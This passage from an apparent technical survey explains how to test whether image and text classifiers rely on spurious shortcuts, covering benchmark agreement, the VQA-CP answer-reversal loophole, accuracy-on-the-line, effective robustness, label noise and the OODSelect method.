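For each pair of benchmarks, Bell and colleagues calculate the difference in K and the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies. If K captures what the benchmarks measure, the correlation should fall as the difference grows. The agreement slope in the table shows how fast it falls. For Waterbirds, it falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K. Animals vs. Plants, the control, has a slope of about zero, so it fails this test after passing the other two.

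Waterbirds and Citybirds have the steepest slopes, but they are near copies of each other, so one would expect them to agree. This one pair, which has no difference in K, helps make both slopes steep.

MultiNLI's failure is less convincing than it looks in the table. K depends on the base model, which is BERT for text and ResNet-50 for images, and Bell and colleagues themselves say that K isn't comparable between the two. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark, and a single comparison can't produce a slope, so MultiNLI's slope must come mostly from comparisons with image benchmarks. The same objection applies to CivilComments, which passes. Sagawa and colleagues also raised MultiNLI's worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% with group DRO, which seems inconsistent with a K near zero.

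The clearest disagreement is between Waterbirds and NICO++. In the published results, DFR is the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. The difference in K, which is 1.32 for Waterbirds and -0.47 for NICO++, may explain this. Reweighting by context doesn't help on the worst group of NICO++, so the difficulty probably has another cause. Some researchers use NICO++ for a different purpose. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) trains a model on foxes and wolves in the same four contexts, then tests it in two new ones. This tests whether the model works in unfamiliar scenes, not whether it depends on a misleading link between scene and animal.

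Chance may also affect how the methods rank. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, three methods score 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on NICO++. These scores equal 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45, as they would if the team had scored three training runs on a worst group of only 15 images. The methods would then differ by one or two correct answers out of 45, too few to support a ranking.

Bell and colleagues suggest computing K for a new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the nearest K, and using the method that does best on that benchmark. They tried this on eight datasets and compared it with picking the method that does best on average, either over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. Using the nearest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. But most of the gains were small, and on MetaShift it selected a method that scored 72.3% when another scored 80.0%.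 Averaged over the eight datasets, their published figures come to 71.8% for the nearest benchmark, 72.3% for the average over valid benchmarks and 71.5% for the average over all benchmarks. These results support excluding invalid benchmarks more than choosing a benchmark by K.

### What group labels can miss

All of these tests rely on the group labels. As Bell and colleagues randomly flipped more of the background labels in Waterbirds, K became less able to detect the shortcut. Rare groups are especially vulnerable to such errors. If 95% of waterbirds are on water and 5% of the background labels are wrong, about half of the training images labelled "waterbird on land" will show a waterbird on water. Reweighting then puts much of the extra weight on examples where the shortcut works.

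Labels for a closely related attribute can be useful. Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA with lipstick labels in place of gender labels, together with four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the true groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training. They still needed the gender labels to measure accuracy on the true groups.

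Even perfect group labels would cover only the shortcut they were made for. CheXpert does well in Bell and colleagues' tests, but its groups are based on race and gender, so its worst-group score can't show whether a model relies on chest tubes. According to *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, the group information in standard benchmarks does not fully capture their spurious correlations. For example, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the rare group in Waterbirds, and most of the methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The ordinary benchmark keeps that mix fixed, so it cannot reveal this weakness.

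A named shortcut can also take more than one form. In Waterbirds, each kind of bird goes with one kind of background. *Spawrious*, which uses generated pictures of four dog breeds, has versions like this and others where two breeds share two backgrounds in training and the other two breeds appear on those backgrounds in the test. A small network with standard training scored 65.7% on the hardest version with one main background per breed and 47.0% on the hardest with shared backgrounds.

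Agreement between benchmarks does not solve this problem, because both may miss the same shortcut. Suppose the waterbirds in the original photographs were sharper than the landbirds. A model could use sharpness on any background, so it would do well in all four groups of Waterbirds. It would do equally well on Citybirds, which pastes birds onto backgrounds in the same way, so both benchmarks would overstate its robustness. K wouldn't reveal the cue either, since the standard and reweighted models could both use it.

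The agreement test is better at finding a benchmark that behaves oddly than at showing that a set of benchmarks is sound. It also reveals little about shortcuts that no benchmark covers. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) makes the related criticism that existing benchmarks cover few tasks and few spurious correlations, and that they depend on the groups being known already.

### When methods exploit the benchmark's design

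A benchmark built around a named shortcut can still mislead if researchers know exactly how the test changes that shortcut. This happened in visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about an image. In VQA v2, a widely used dataset for this task, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer yes, so a model can often guess correctly without using the image.

VQA-CP is a benchmark meant to penalise such guessing. Its creators sorted the questions in VQA v2 into 65 types by their first few words, then grouped them by type and answer and assigned whole groups to the training or test set. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that answers common in training for a given question type are therefore rare in the test set, and vice versa.

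A method can exploit this by guessing at random. Suppose 90% of the training answers to some type of question are yes and 90% of the test answers are no. A program that guesses with the training frequencies reversed will answer no 90% of the time and be right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Teney and colleagues wrote such a program. The table compares its accuracy on VQA-CP with that of a standard model, the best published result for each type of answer, and two other simple methods. The last column gives accuracy on 8,000 questions they held out from the training data.

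| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All test questions | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% |
| Best published result in each column | 72.8% | 31.1% | 47.2% | 52.0% | |
| Random answers, frequencies reversed | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| Standard model without its top answer | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% |
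| Standard model with random-image training | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% |

The random program uses neither the image nor the rest of the question, yet it beats every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It fails on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers to guess. A standard model does almost as well on yes/no questions when its top-ranked answer is blocked.

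Random-image training is closer to the published methods. It pairs some training questions with unrelated images and teaches the model to give the usual answer a low score then. Its total of 55.4% is higher than any published result in the comparison, but nearly all of the gain over the standard model comes from yes/no and number questions, and it gains only 0.2 points on other questions.

Two common practices hid the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used the test set to choose their settings, which favours settings that happen to reverse the answers. They then usually retrained the method on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, to show that it still worked under normal conditions. With random-image training, the retrained model is only 2.7 points worse than the standard one, but the model trained on VQA-CP is 10.5 points worse on the held-out questions.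 Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data, and looking mainly at questions whose answers are not yes, no or a number.

VQA-CP would probably have passed the tests for failure and separation, because standard training does badly on it and methods get very different scores. Both tests work only if methods raise their scores by relying less on the shortcut, but these methods relied on it in reverse.

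### Testing several shortcuts at once

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built a successor, VQA-VS, with nine out-of-distribution test sets. Each covers one shortcut, such as the question type, a keyword, an object in the image, or a combination of these. To build a set, they grouped held-out questions that share a cue, for instance those with the keyword "banana". Where some answers were much more common than others within a group, they kept only the questions with rare answers. They did not change the training data, so a method can't succeed just by reversing the training frequencies.

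Methods that had done well on VQA-CP mostly stopped helping on VQA-VS. LMH, an extension of the LearnedMixin method that Mikula and colleagues tested on SQuAD, raises a standard model from 41.6% to 52.0% on VQA-CP. On VQA-VS, it improves results on three of the nine test sets, by less than a point each, and lowers them on the other six. A method called SSL gains 16 points on VQA-CP but does worse than the standard model on all nine VQA-VS test sets. When Si and colleagues chose SSL's settings with out-of-distribution data, as most researchers had done on VQA-CP, it did slightly better than the standard model, which suggests that part of its earlier success came from how researchers chose its settings.

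VQA-CP and VQA-VS rank models very differently. Kendall's tau between their rankings of the eight models in the main comparison, calculated from the published scores, is -0.07. Between the rankings by VQA-VS and by in-distribution accuracy, it is 0.64. The overlap in test questions favors the second figure, since VQA-VS's nine test sets are subsets of the in-distribution test questions. Still, VQA-CP would have been almost no help in choosing a model that does well on all nine.

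LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and text, is the best model on all nine sets. It may be a better model overall without relying less on shortcuts. Its accuracy falls by 26% from the in-distribution test to the average of the nine sets, compared with 28% for the standard model and 19% for LMH. But LMH's drop is smaller because its in-distribution accuracy is more than 8 points below the standard model's. Its average over the nine sets is also slightly lower.

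The nine test sets also overlap, so they are not nine independent checks. For example, 79% of the questions in the question-type set are in the key-object set too. All nine shortcuts are built from question types, keywords and objects that someone had labelled, so none of the test sets targets a model that relies on something else, such as an image's lighting.

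## Comparing test accuracy with in-distribution accuracy

All the checks so far require a known shortcut. A tester who doesn't know of one can still compare each model's scores on ID and OOD examples. The gap between one model's two scores is weak evidence about shortcuts. The pattern across many models is more informative, but researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

### The size of the drop

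A model that scores 90% on in-distribution examples and 70% on a new test set may have relied on a cue that doesn't predict the label in the new set. The new examples may also be harder, or some of their labels may be wrong. If there are two classes and 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, the label errors alone lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To keep label errors from inflating the drops in accuracy, they chose natural test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. They note that another researcher had raised possible label problems in one of these sets, ObjectNet, but that a substantial drop remained after he accounted for them.

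Human accuracy is a useful check on difficulty. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers later collected with the original procedure. Models are less accurate on ImageNetV2, so its images are not simply harder for everyone.

The images in a new test set can be harder for current models, whatever those models learned in training. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a re-creation of it. They tested models trained on ImageNet on both sets, without any training on CIFAR-10. Nothing in these models' training favoured the original, but they also did worse on the re-creation, by a smaller margin than models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original, and part from images that are harder for current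 methods.

A test can also change something that never had any relation to the label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) added a line to every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of class, and made the line brighter in the test images. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27%. In another experiment, the line's colour was linked to the class during training only, which made it a real shortcut, and accuracy fell by around 10% or more. Someone judging by the size of the drop could easily have mistaken the first experiment for the test of shortcuts.

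Some benchmarks are designed to produce a drop in accuracy. ImageNet-A consists of labelled photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so a low score for that network is expected. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet were close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy on it rose steeply among the better models.

A small drop is also inconclusive, because a test that keeps the shortcut will produce one. Drops are also hard to compare between models. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new test, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5. To judge whether 14 points is a lot for a model that starts at 90%, a tester needs to know how much other models at that level lose.

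### A line through many models

Miller and colleagues compared in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores using more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test evaluations. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on one, scored them on held-out examples from it and on the other dataset, and plotted the two scores against each other.

They plotted accuracy on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on the standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Raw accuracy can't rise above 100%, so a relation between two accuracies tends to bend near the top, and the probit scale largely removes the bend. In the earlier example with two features, a model's accuracy was Φ(signal/noise), so the probit of that accuracy is signal/noise.

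On this scale, the models often lay very close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for (1 is a perfect fit).

| Training data | What changes in the test | Number of models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New images collected in a similar way (ImageNetV2) | 219 | 0.996 |
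| Satellite images (FMoW-WILDS) | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam-WILDS), pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The line was usually below the diagonal where ID and OOD accuracy are equal, so models lost accuracy on OOD data, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training image, often followed the same line as modern networks.

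Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. The test multiplies the distance between the centres by α, moves them somewhat in a random direction, and multiplies the noise by γ. For any linear classifier that has no information about the random direction, they prove that

probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy),

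and the approximation improves as the number of features grows. If the classes move to 70% of their original distance and the noise stays the same, the slope is 0.7 for every such classifier.

This works because the shift weakens all the useful features in the same proportion and is otherwise unrelated to anything the classifiers have learned. A test for shortcuts should instead change a particular feature that some models use and others don't. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the relation can become highly non-linear if someone who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift.

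### Effective robustness

Once there is a line, a tester can measure how far a model lies above or below it. Taori and colleagues call this effective robustness. If β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x, then

effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

They fitted the line to 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet without any special attempt to make them robust. They used the logit scale, which gives results similar to those from the probit scale.

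To apply this to their two imagined models, suppose standard models follow the line probit(OOD) = 0.9 × probit(ID) − 0.3. The slope and intercept are invented for illustration.

| ID accuracy | Probit of ID accuracy | Predicted probit of OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Actual OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.46 | 67.6% | 75% | +7.4 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.85 | 80.3% | 76% | −4.3 points |

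The first model does better than expected for its ID accuracy, and the second does worse, even though the second has the higher OOD score.

On real models, Taori and colleagues found that few methods produced much effective robustness on natural test sets. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. A ResNet trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. But more data didn't always help. One model trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

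A model's effective robustness can also rise when its accuracy falls. Taori and colleagues tested some models trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. On a test of neighbouring video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 versions had an OOD accuracy 8.5 points lower, on average, than the models they were based on.

Random guessing has the same effect, as Miller and colleagues point out. If a two-class model on the invented line, with 90% ID and 80.3% OOD accuracy, guesses on half of the examples, its accuracy falls to 70% ID and 65.2% OOD. The line predicts only 56.8% OOD accuracy for a model with 70% ID accuracy, so guessing has added 8.3 points of effective robustness. A tester should therefore always report OOD accuracy alongside effective robustness.

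### What the line seems to imply about shortcuts

If shortcuts often did serious harm, one would expect some models with higher ID accuracy to have lower OOD accuracy, because a shortcut helps on ID examples and hurts where it fails. Taori et al. and Miller et al. mostly found that models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. According to Salaudeen, Zhang et al. (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, researchers commonly take this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

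The two papers that gave rise to this view are more cautious. Miller and colleagues say that a practitioner can choose the best model by ID accuracy if the line holds for the shifts that matter, and they stress that condition. They also say that researchers should not work only on ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues regard natural shifts as an unsolved problem because even the best models were far from closing the gap between the two scores.

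Contrary to the common reading, Salaudeen and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line is evidence about the tests rather than about shortcuts in general. Most popular OOD tests lack the shifts that would hurt models that use a shortcut, so those models keep their advantage. Stanford HAI's article about the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), explains that a benchmark is misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still generalize well to the test.

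The basic argument is hard to dispute in the extreme case where the models fall on a perfect rising line, because the OOD test then ranks them in the same order as the ID test. If models that use shortcuts rank higher on the ID test, they also rank higher on the OOD test, so the OOD test doesn't help to choose between the models.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions that they describe as necessary and sufficient for a change in the data to reveal reliance on a shortcut. They claim that accuracy on the line, the strong positive correlation between in-distribution and test accuracy, disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives the clearest wording of one condition, that the test must reverse the shortcut's relation to the label or sufficiently reduce the shortcut's signal relative to the noise.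 But it claims only that tests with a reversal show no strong positive correlation. Reducing the signal is a weaker change, and the correlation may well remain after it.

Salaudeen and colleagues then examined datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two collections that researchers often use to test generalization. Most of the datasets showed accuracy on the line, and the team concludes that these are misspecified for judging robustness to shortcuts.

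*Spawrious* had reached a similar view of DomainBed two years earlier by looking at how the datasets were made. Only one of DomainBed's seven datasets, a coloured version of the MNIST handwritten digits, explicitly links the label to an irrelevant feature. The WILDS satellite images, whose test does not reverse the training correlations, also fit the argument well, with an R² of 0.984.

The authors recommend that researchers prioritize benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging results over many datasets, and reconsider how they select models. They suggest finding better tests by looking for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

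By their criterion, a test with a strong line should be poor at exposing shortcuts or, equivalently, a test that is good at exposing them should have no strong line. This does not imply that a test without a line is good at exposing shortcuts, although the Stanford article describes benchmarks without accuracy on the line as well-specified. Both the criterion's claim and this further one need checking.

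### When the line breaks for other reasons

The linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and test accuracy can disappear even when the test doesn't target a known shortcut. R² was only 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 test images, but 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. Neither kind of noise targets a cue that the models use in place of the object, so the weak fit with ordinary noise has a different cause.

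Problems with the test data can also weaken the linear fit. On YTBB-Robust, one of the video test sets Taori and colleagues used, the fit was 0.83, compared with 0.95 or more on three others. They attribute this mainly to categories that don't match ImageNet's well. The small size of the video test sets may also have contributed.

A test so hard that every model scores close to chance also produces no rising line, because the points lie flat along the bottom of the plot. An earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues found this pattern for models trained on infographics and tested on quick sketches. Such a test has no accuracy on the line, but it can't separate robust models from others because none can do the task.

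Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images, is the most puzzling case. Its test images come from a hospital that isn't in the training data. Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on it. Among models with an ID accuracy of 95%, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced this variation but didn't remove it.

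### How the choice of models hides a falling line

Camelyon17 also shows how much the pattern depends on the models in the plot. In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at it again and found inverse lines. (Teney also led the study of VQA-CP described above.)

The researchers started with ten copies of one image network that differed only in the random numbers used in pretraining. For each copy, they retrained only the last layer, using ten random starting points and between one and ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 models with standard training. They plotted the results for each pretrained copy separately, and in nearly all the plots, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose.

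The downward trends were hard to see because the models' ID accuracies were so similar. To get a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained more last layers, 24 at a time, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features. Some of the resulting models had lower ID accuracy and higher OOD accuracy than any of the standard models, which made the downward trends obvious. In several plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

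Then they kept only the standard models trained for ten passes and put all ten copies in one plot, as a less careful study might have done. The falling lines vanished, and the points formed a vertical band, as they had for Wenzel and colleagues. The same dataset has therefore produced a scatter with no trend, a vertical band and a set of falling lines, depending on which models people plotted.

Teney and colleagues found inverse lines on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where they used worst-group accuracy as the OOD score. This supports Salaudeen and colleagues, since Waterbirds was built to expose a known shortcut. Another was a set of scientific abstracts, where models had to predict each paper's category and the test abstracts came from a different period than the training ones. Some of the methods compared on that dataset correct for changes in how common each category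 is, so those changes may explain part of the inverse line.

Teney and colleagues also warn against the common practice of tuning each method for the highest ID accuracy and discarding the other results, which can remove evidence of how ID and OOD accuracy are related. *Spawrious* reports no correlation between the two on its own benchmark, but all its methods had an ID accuracy of 98% to 99%. Teney and colleagues point out that such a narrow range would hide either a positive or a negative correlation.

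It is still unclear how often inverse lines occur. Teney and colleagues say they can't estimate this, and many of their Camelyon17 models came from a method chosen to produce variety. But their results show that an audit like the one by Salaudeen and colleagues should report which models it used, because a dataset may pass with one set of models and fail with another.

### Noisy training labels

Errors in the training labels can also turn a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy into a negative one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) first showed this with coloured digits in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. The task was to say whether a digit was below five, and the colour helped to predict the answer. They flipped some of the training labels and trained a small network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour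 and answer. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were flipped, but when many were flipped, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

They repeated the experiment with satellite images, after linking the region of the world to the type of object in the training data. They trained more than 400 models, some on clean labels and some on labels corrupted with a probability of 0.5.

| Training labels | Do the models fit every label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
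|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |

Noisy labels therefore reverse the line only if the models fit the noise and the data contain irrelevant or misleading features that let them do so. Sanyal and colleagues report evidence that the built-in shortcut was also necessary in these two datasets.

The real features can't account for a wrong label, so to fit one, a model has to put weight on features that happen to single out that example. This does little harm on ID examples but more when the test changes those features. More training data can make the problem worse because it contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with 300 features, only one of them relevant, extra data raised ID accuracy with or without label noise, but lowered OOD accuracy when labels were noisy.

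Their theorem puts a lower bound on the resulting errors. In a simplified case, a classifier weights n irrelevant features equally, and the test shifts each of them against the correct answer by half a standard deviation on average. If the classifier's original margin is half the average total effect of the shift, the probability of an error is at least 1 − e^(−n/32). This lower bound is about 46% for 20 irrelevant features and about 96% for 100.

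If models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower test accuracy, that is a sign that they depend on features the test has changed. Those features need not be a shortcut in the usual sense, since they may be thousands of small coincidences in the training data that the models memorised. It is worth checking the training labels, and whether the models fit them perfectly, before concluding that the test has exposed a shortcut.

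The clean-label results are just as relevant to the claim by Salaudeen and colleagues. Sanyal and colleagues built a shortcut into the training data and tested on data without it, and test accuracy still rose with in-distribution accuracy. They conclude that a shortcut without label noise was not enough to reverse this trend.

### Four models on a test without the shortcut

Extending the two-feature example shows how a good test can have a rising line. As before, model A uses only the task feature, and model B uses the sum of the task feature and the shortcut. Each model now has a weak version, for which both features have a signal of 0.5, and a strong version, for which both have a signal of 1.5. The noise stays at 1, and the test removes the shortcut completely. All the figures are calculated from the normal distribution, not taken from a published study.

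| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak A | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Weak B | 76.0% | 63.8% |
| Strong A | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Strong B | 98.3% | 85.6% |

The OOD test ranks A above B in both equally able pairs, while the ID test wrongly ranks B above A. Yet across all four models, ID and OOD accuracy on the probit scale have a correlation of about 0.74 (R² = 0.55). Miller and colleagues list wildlife models trained from scratch among their linear trends with a slightly lower R² of 0.536.

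The correlation is positive because the strong models do better than the weak ones on both tests, and this difference outweighs the effect of the shortcut. If the two versions had signals of 0.9 and 1.1 instead, the correlation on the same test would be about −0.50. The correlation would therefore be positive across a wide range of models and negative across similar ones, even though the test is equally good in both cases.

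The correlation also depends on which types of model a study includes. The two B models, and any others of that type, lie on a line where the probit of OOD accuracy is exactly half that of ID accuracy. A study that included only B models would find a perfect correlation between the two probits and might reject a test that removes the shortcut completely. Something similar may explain the satellite results with clean labels, where all the models had learned from the same data with the same built-in shortcut.

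Effective robustness does better here. If the baseline is the line through the B models, weak A is 9.3 points above it and strong A is 16.0. The result depends on the baseline, though. If the tester fits the line to all four models, weak A is only 0.6 points above it.

Effective robustness would correctly rank A above B even on a test that left the shortcut at half strength, where B still beats A on raw accuracy. The A models would be 4.5 and 6.3 points above the line through the B models. The ranking would be wrong if the test weakened the task feature more than the shortcut, because A would then lose more accuracy than its ID accuracy predicts. A high value is evidence of robustness only if the tester has reason to think that the test weakens shortcuts more than the task feature.

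The correlation can still help compare tests when the models stay the same. For these four models, it is 0.96 if the test keeps half of the shortcut, 0.74 if it removes the shortcut and 0.05 if it reverses it. Someone choosing between OOD tests could score one varied set of models on all of them and count a lower correlation in a test's favour, after ruling out noise, bad labels and extreme difficulty. A fixed cut-off for a "strong" correlation would be hard to defend.

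A test can also rank models fairly well even if its accuracy has a strong linear relationship with in-distribution (ID) accuracy. On SQuAD, the ranking by ID accuracy agreed with the ranking by shortcut reliance, with a tau of 0.70. An out-of-distribution test whose accuracy rose in a perfect line with ID accuracy would have given the same ranking and the same tau, so it would have been redundant.

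Another reason for caution is that the line usually describes the whole test set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* finds large subsets of popular out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, sometimes more than half of the examples, on which higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy.

### When nobody knows what a model was trained on

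Each of these comparisons needs an in-distribution score. That is easy to obtain for a model trained from scratch on one dataset, but most current models are pretrained on large amounts of other data.

Miller and colleagues had already run into this problem. They still called the task's own training data ID, but noted that pretraining on another dataset changes what the term means. Models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch when they were then trained on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images, but followed a different line on the wildlife photographs.

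Models that had not been trained on the task did not follow the usual line relating accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on its re-creation. ImageNet models used this way had a smaller gap than usual between the two scores. Two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, were slightly above the line but below the ImageNet models. CIFAR-10 was not really an in-distribution test for any of these models, so measuring their distance from the line compares them with models trained under quite different conditions.

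*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes avoiding part of the problem by training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and by using several test sets. This helps researchers who compare training methods, but not someone who has to judge a finished model.

If the developer has not disclosed the training data, a tester can't draw held-out examples from the same source. A public dataset that looks in-distribution may differ from the training data, and the supposed out-of-distribution test may have been part of it. The accuracy drop between the two could be large, zero or negative without any change in how the model uses shortcuts. Effective robustness also has no baseline, because the models being compared may all have been trained on different data.

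A tester with access to the model's weights can fine-tune it on a known dataset and treat held-out examples from that dataset as in-distribution. The comparison then covers shortcuts learned during fine-tuning, but not those the model already had. Without access to the weights, a tester can plot several models' scores on two public tests against each other, but if the points fell along a line, that would show only that the two tests rank the models similarly.

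## Searching a test set for examples on which better models do worse

Overall accuracy can hide reliance on a shortcut when a test mixes examples where the cue helps with examples where it misleads. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) shows this with film reviews that a model must label positive or negative. In 5% of the training reviews, a program replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. Freeman's name usually went into positive reviews and Sandler's into negative ones, so the name became a cue to the label.

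The inserted names always matched the sentiment in one part of the training data and matched it 85% of the time in the other. Standard training ignored this division. The alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), penalises a model for using features whose link to the label differs between the parts. The team tested both models on three versions of each test review: the original, one with a name that agreed with the sentiment, and one with a name that contradicted it.

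| Test reviews | Standard training | IRM | IRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% | -14.4 points |
| No inserted name | 75.9% | 71.6% | -4.3 |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% | +9.7 |
| All three versions pooled | 73.9% | 70.4% | -3.5 |
| In-distribution test | 75.5% | 73.3% | -2.2 |

Changing the name from helpful to misleading lowers the standard model's score by almost 30 points and the IRM model's by 5.5. The standard model still has the higher pooled score, because its gains where the name helps outweigh its losses where the name misleads. On a test containing only reviews with inserted names, it would stay ahead until about 60% of the names were misleading. The model that relies on the name would therefore score higher even if the name were wrong half the time and so carried no information.

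The pooled score is also a poor guide to how strong IRM's penalty should be. It is highest, at 74.5%, with the weakest penalty the team tried, but misleading names still lower that model's accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for standard training. With the strongest penalty, the one in the table, the drop is only 4.9 points. This is the average of a 14.8-point drop on negative reviews and a 5.1-point gain on positive ones, so the model still reacts to the names, but on positive reviews the effect is reversed.

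The standard model has higher ID accuracy but does worse on the contradicting reviews. Grunenwald and colleagues knew which reviews these were because they had made them. The OODSelect method searches an existing test set for such examples without labels for the shortcut.

### How OODSelect works

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* introduced the method. It needs many models and a record of which test examples each one gets right:

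1. Train a large and varied set of models on the ID data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out ID examples. The image models in the study range from AlexNet, a network from 2012, to modern transformers.
2. Run every model on every OOD example and fill in a table with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Fix the number of examples to select, S.
4. Search for the S examples on which the models' accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with their ID accuracy.
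5. Repeat with other values of S, and keep the largest set whose correlation is -0.3 or lower.

In symbols, let a be the list of the models' ID accuracies on the probit scale. Let s_j be 1 if the search selects example j and 0 if it doesn't, and let b(s) be the list of the models' accuracies on the selected examples, also on the probit scale. The search tries to

minimise corr(a, b(s)), subject to Σ s_j = S,

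where corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

No computer could try every set. There are so many ways to choose 1,000 examples out of 6,122 that the number has more than 1,000 digits. Adding the best example one at a time isn't guaranteed to work either, because an example's effect depends on which others are already in the set. OODSelect therefore lets each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and minimises

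corr(a, b(s)) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains a neural network. The second term penalises selections of the wrong size, and λ sets how heavily. The search may settle on a good set that isn't the best one.

An invented table with four models and eight test examples shows the kind of example the search is meant to find. The table uses plain accuracy instead of the probit scale to keep the arithmetic simple.

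| Model | ID accuracy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | All eight | Examples 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 37.5% | 100% |
| Q | 70% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| R | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| T | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.5% | 0% |

Accuracy over all eight examples rises with ID accuracy, and the correlation is 0.95. If S is 2, there are 28 possible pairs, and accuracy on examples 6 and 7 has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy, at -0.94. The weakest model gets both right and the two strongest get both wrong.

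### What the search found

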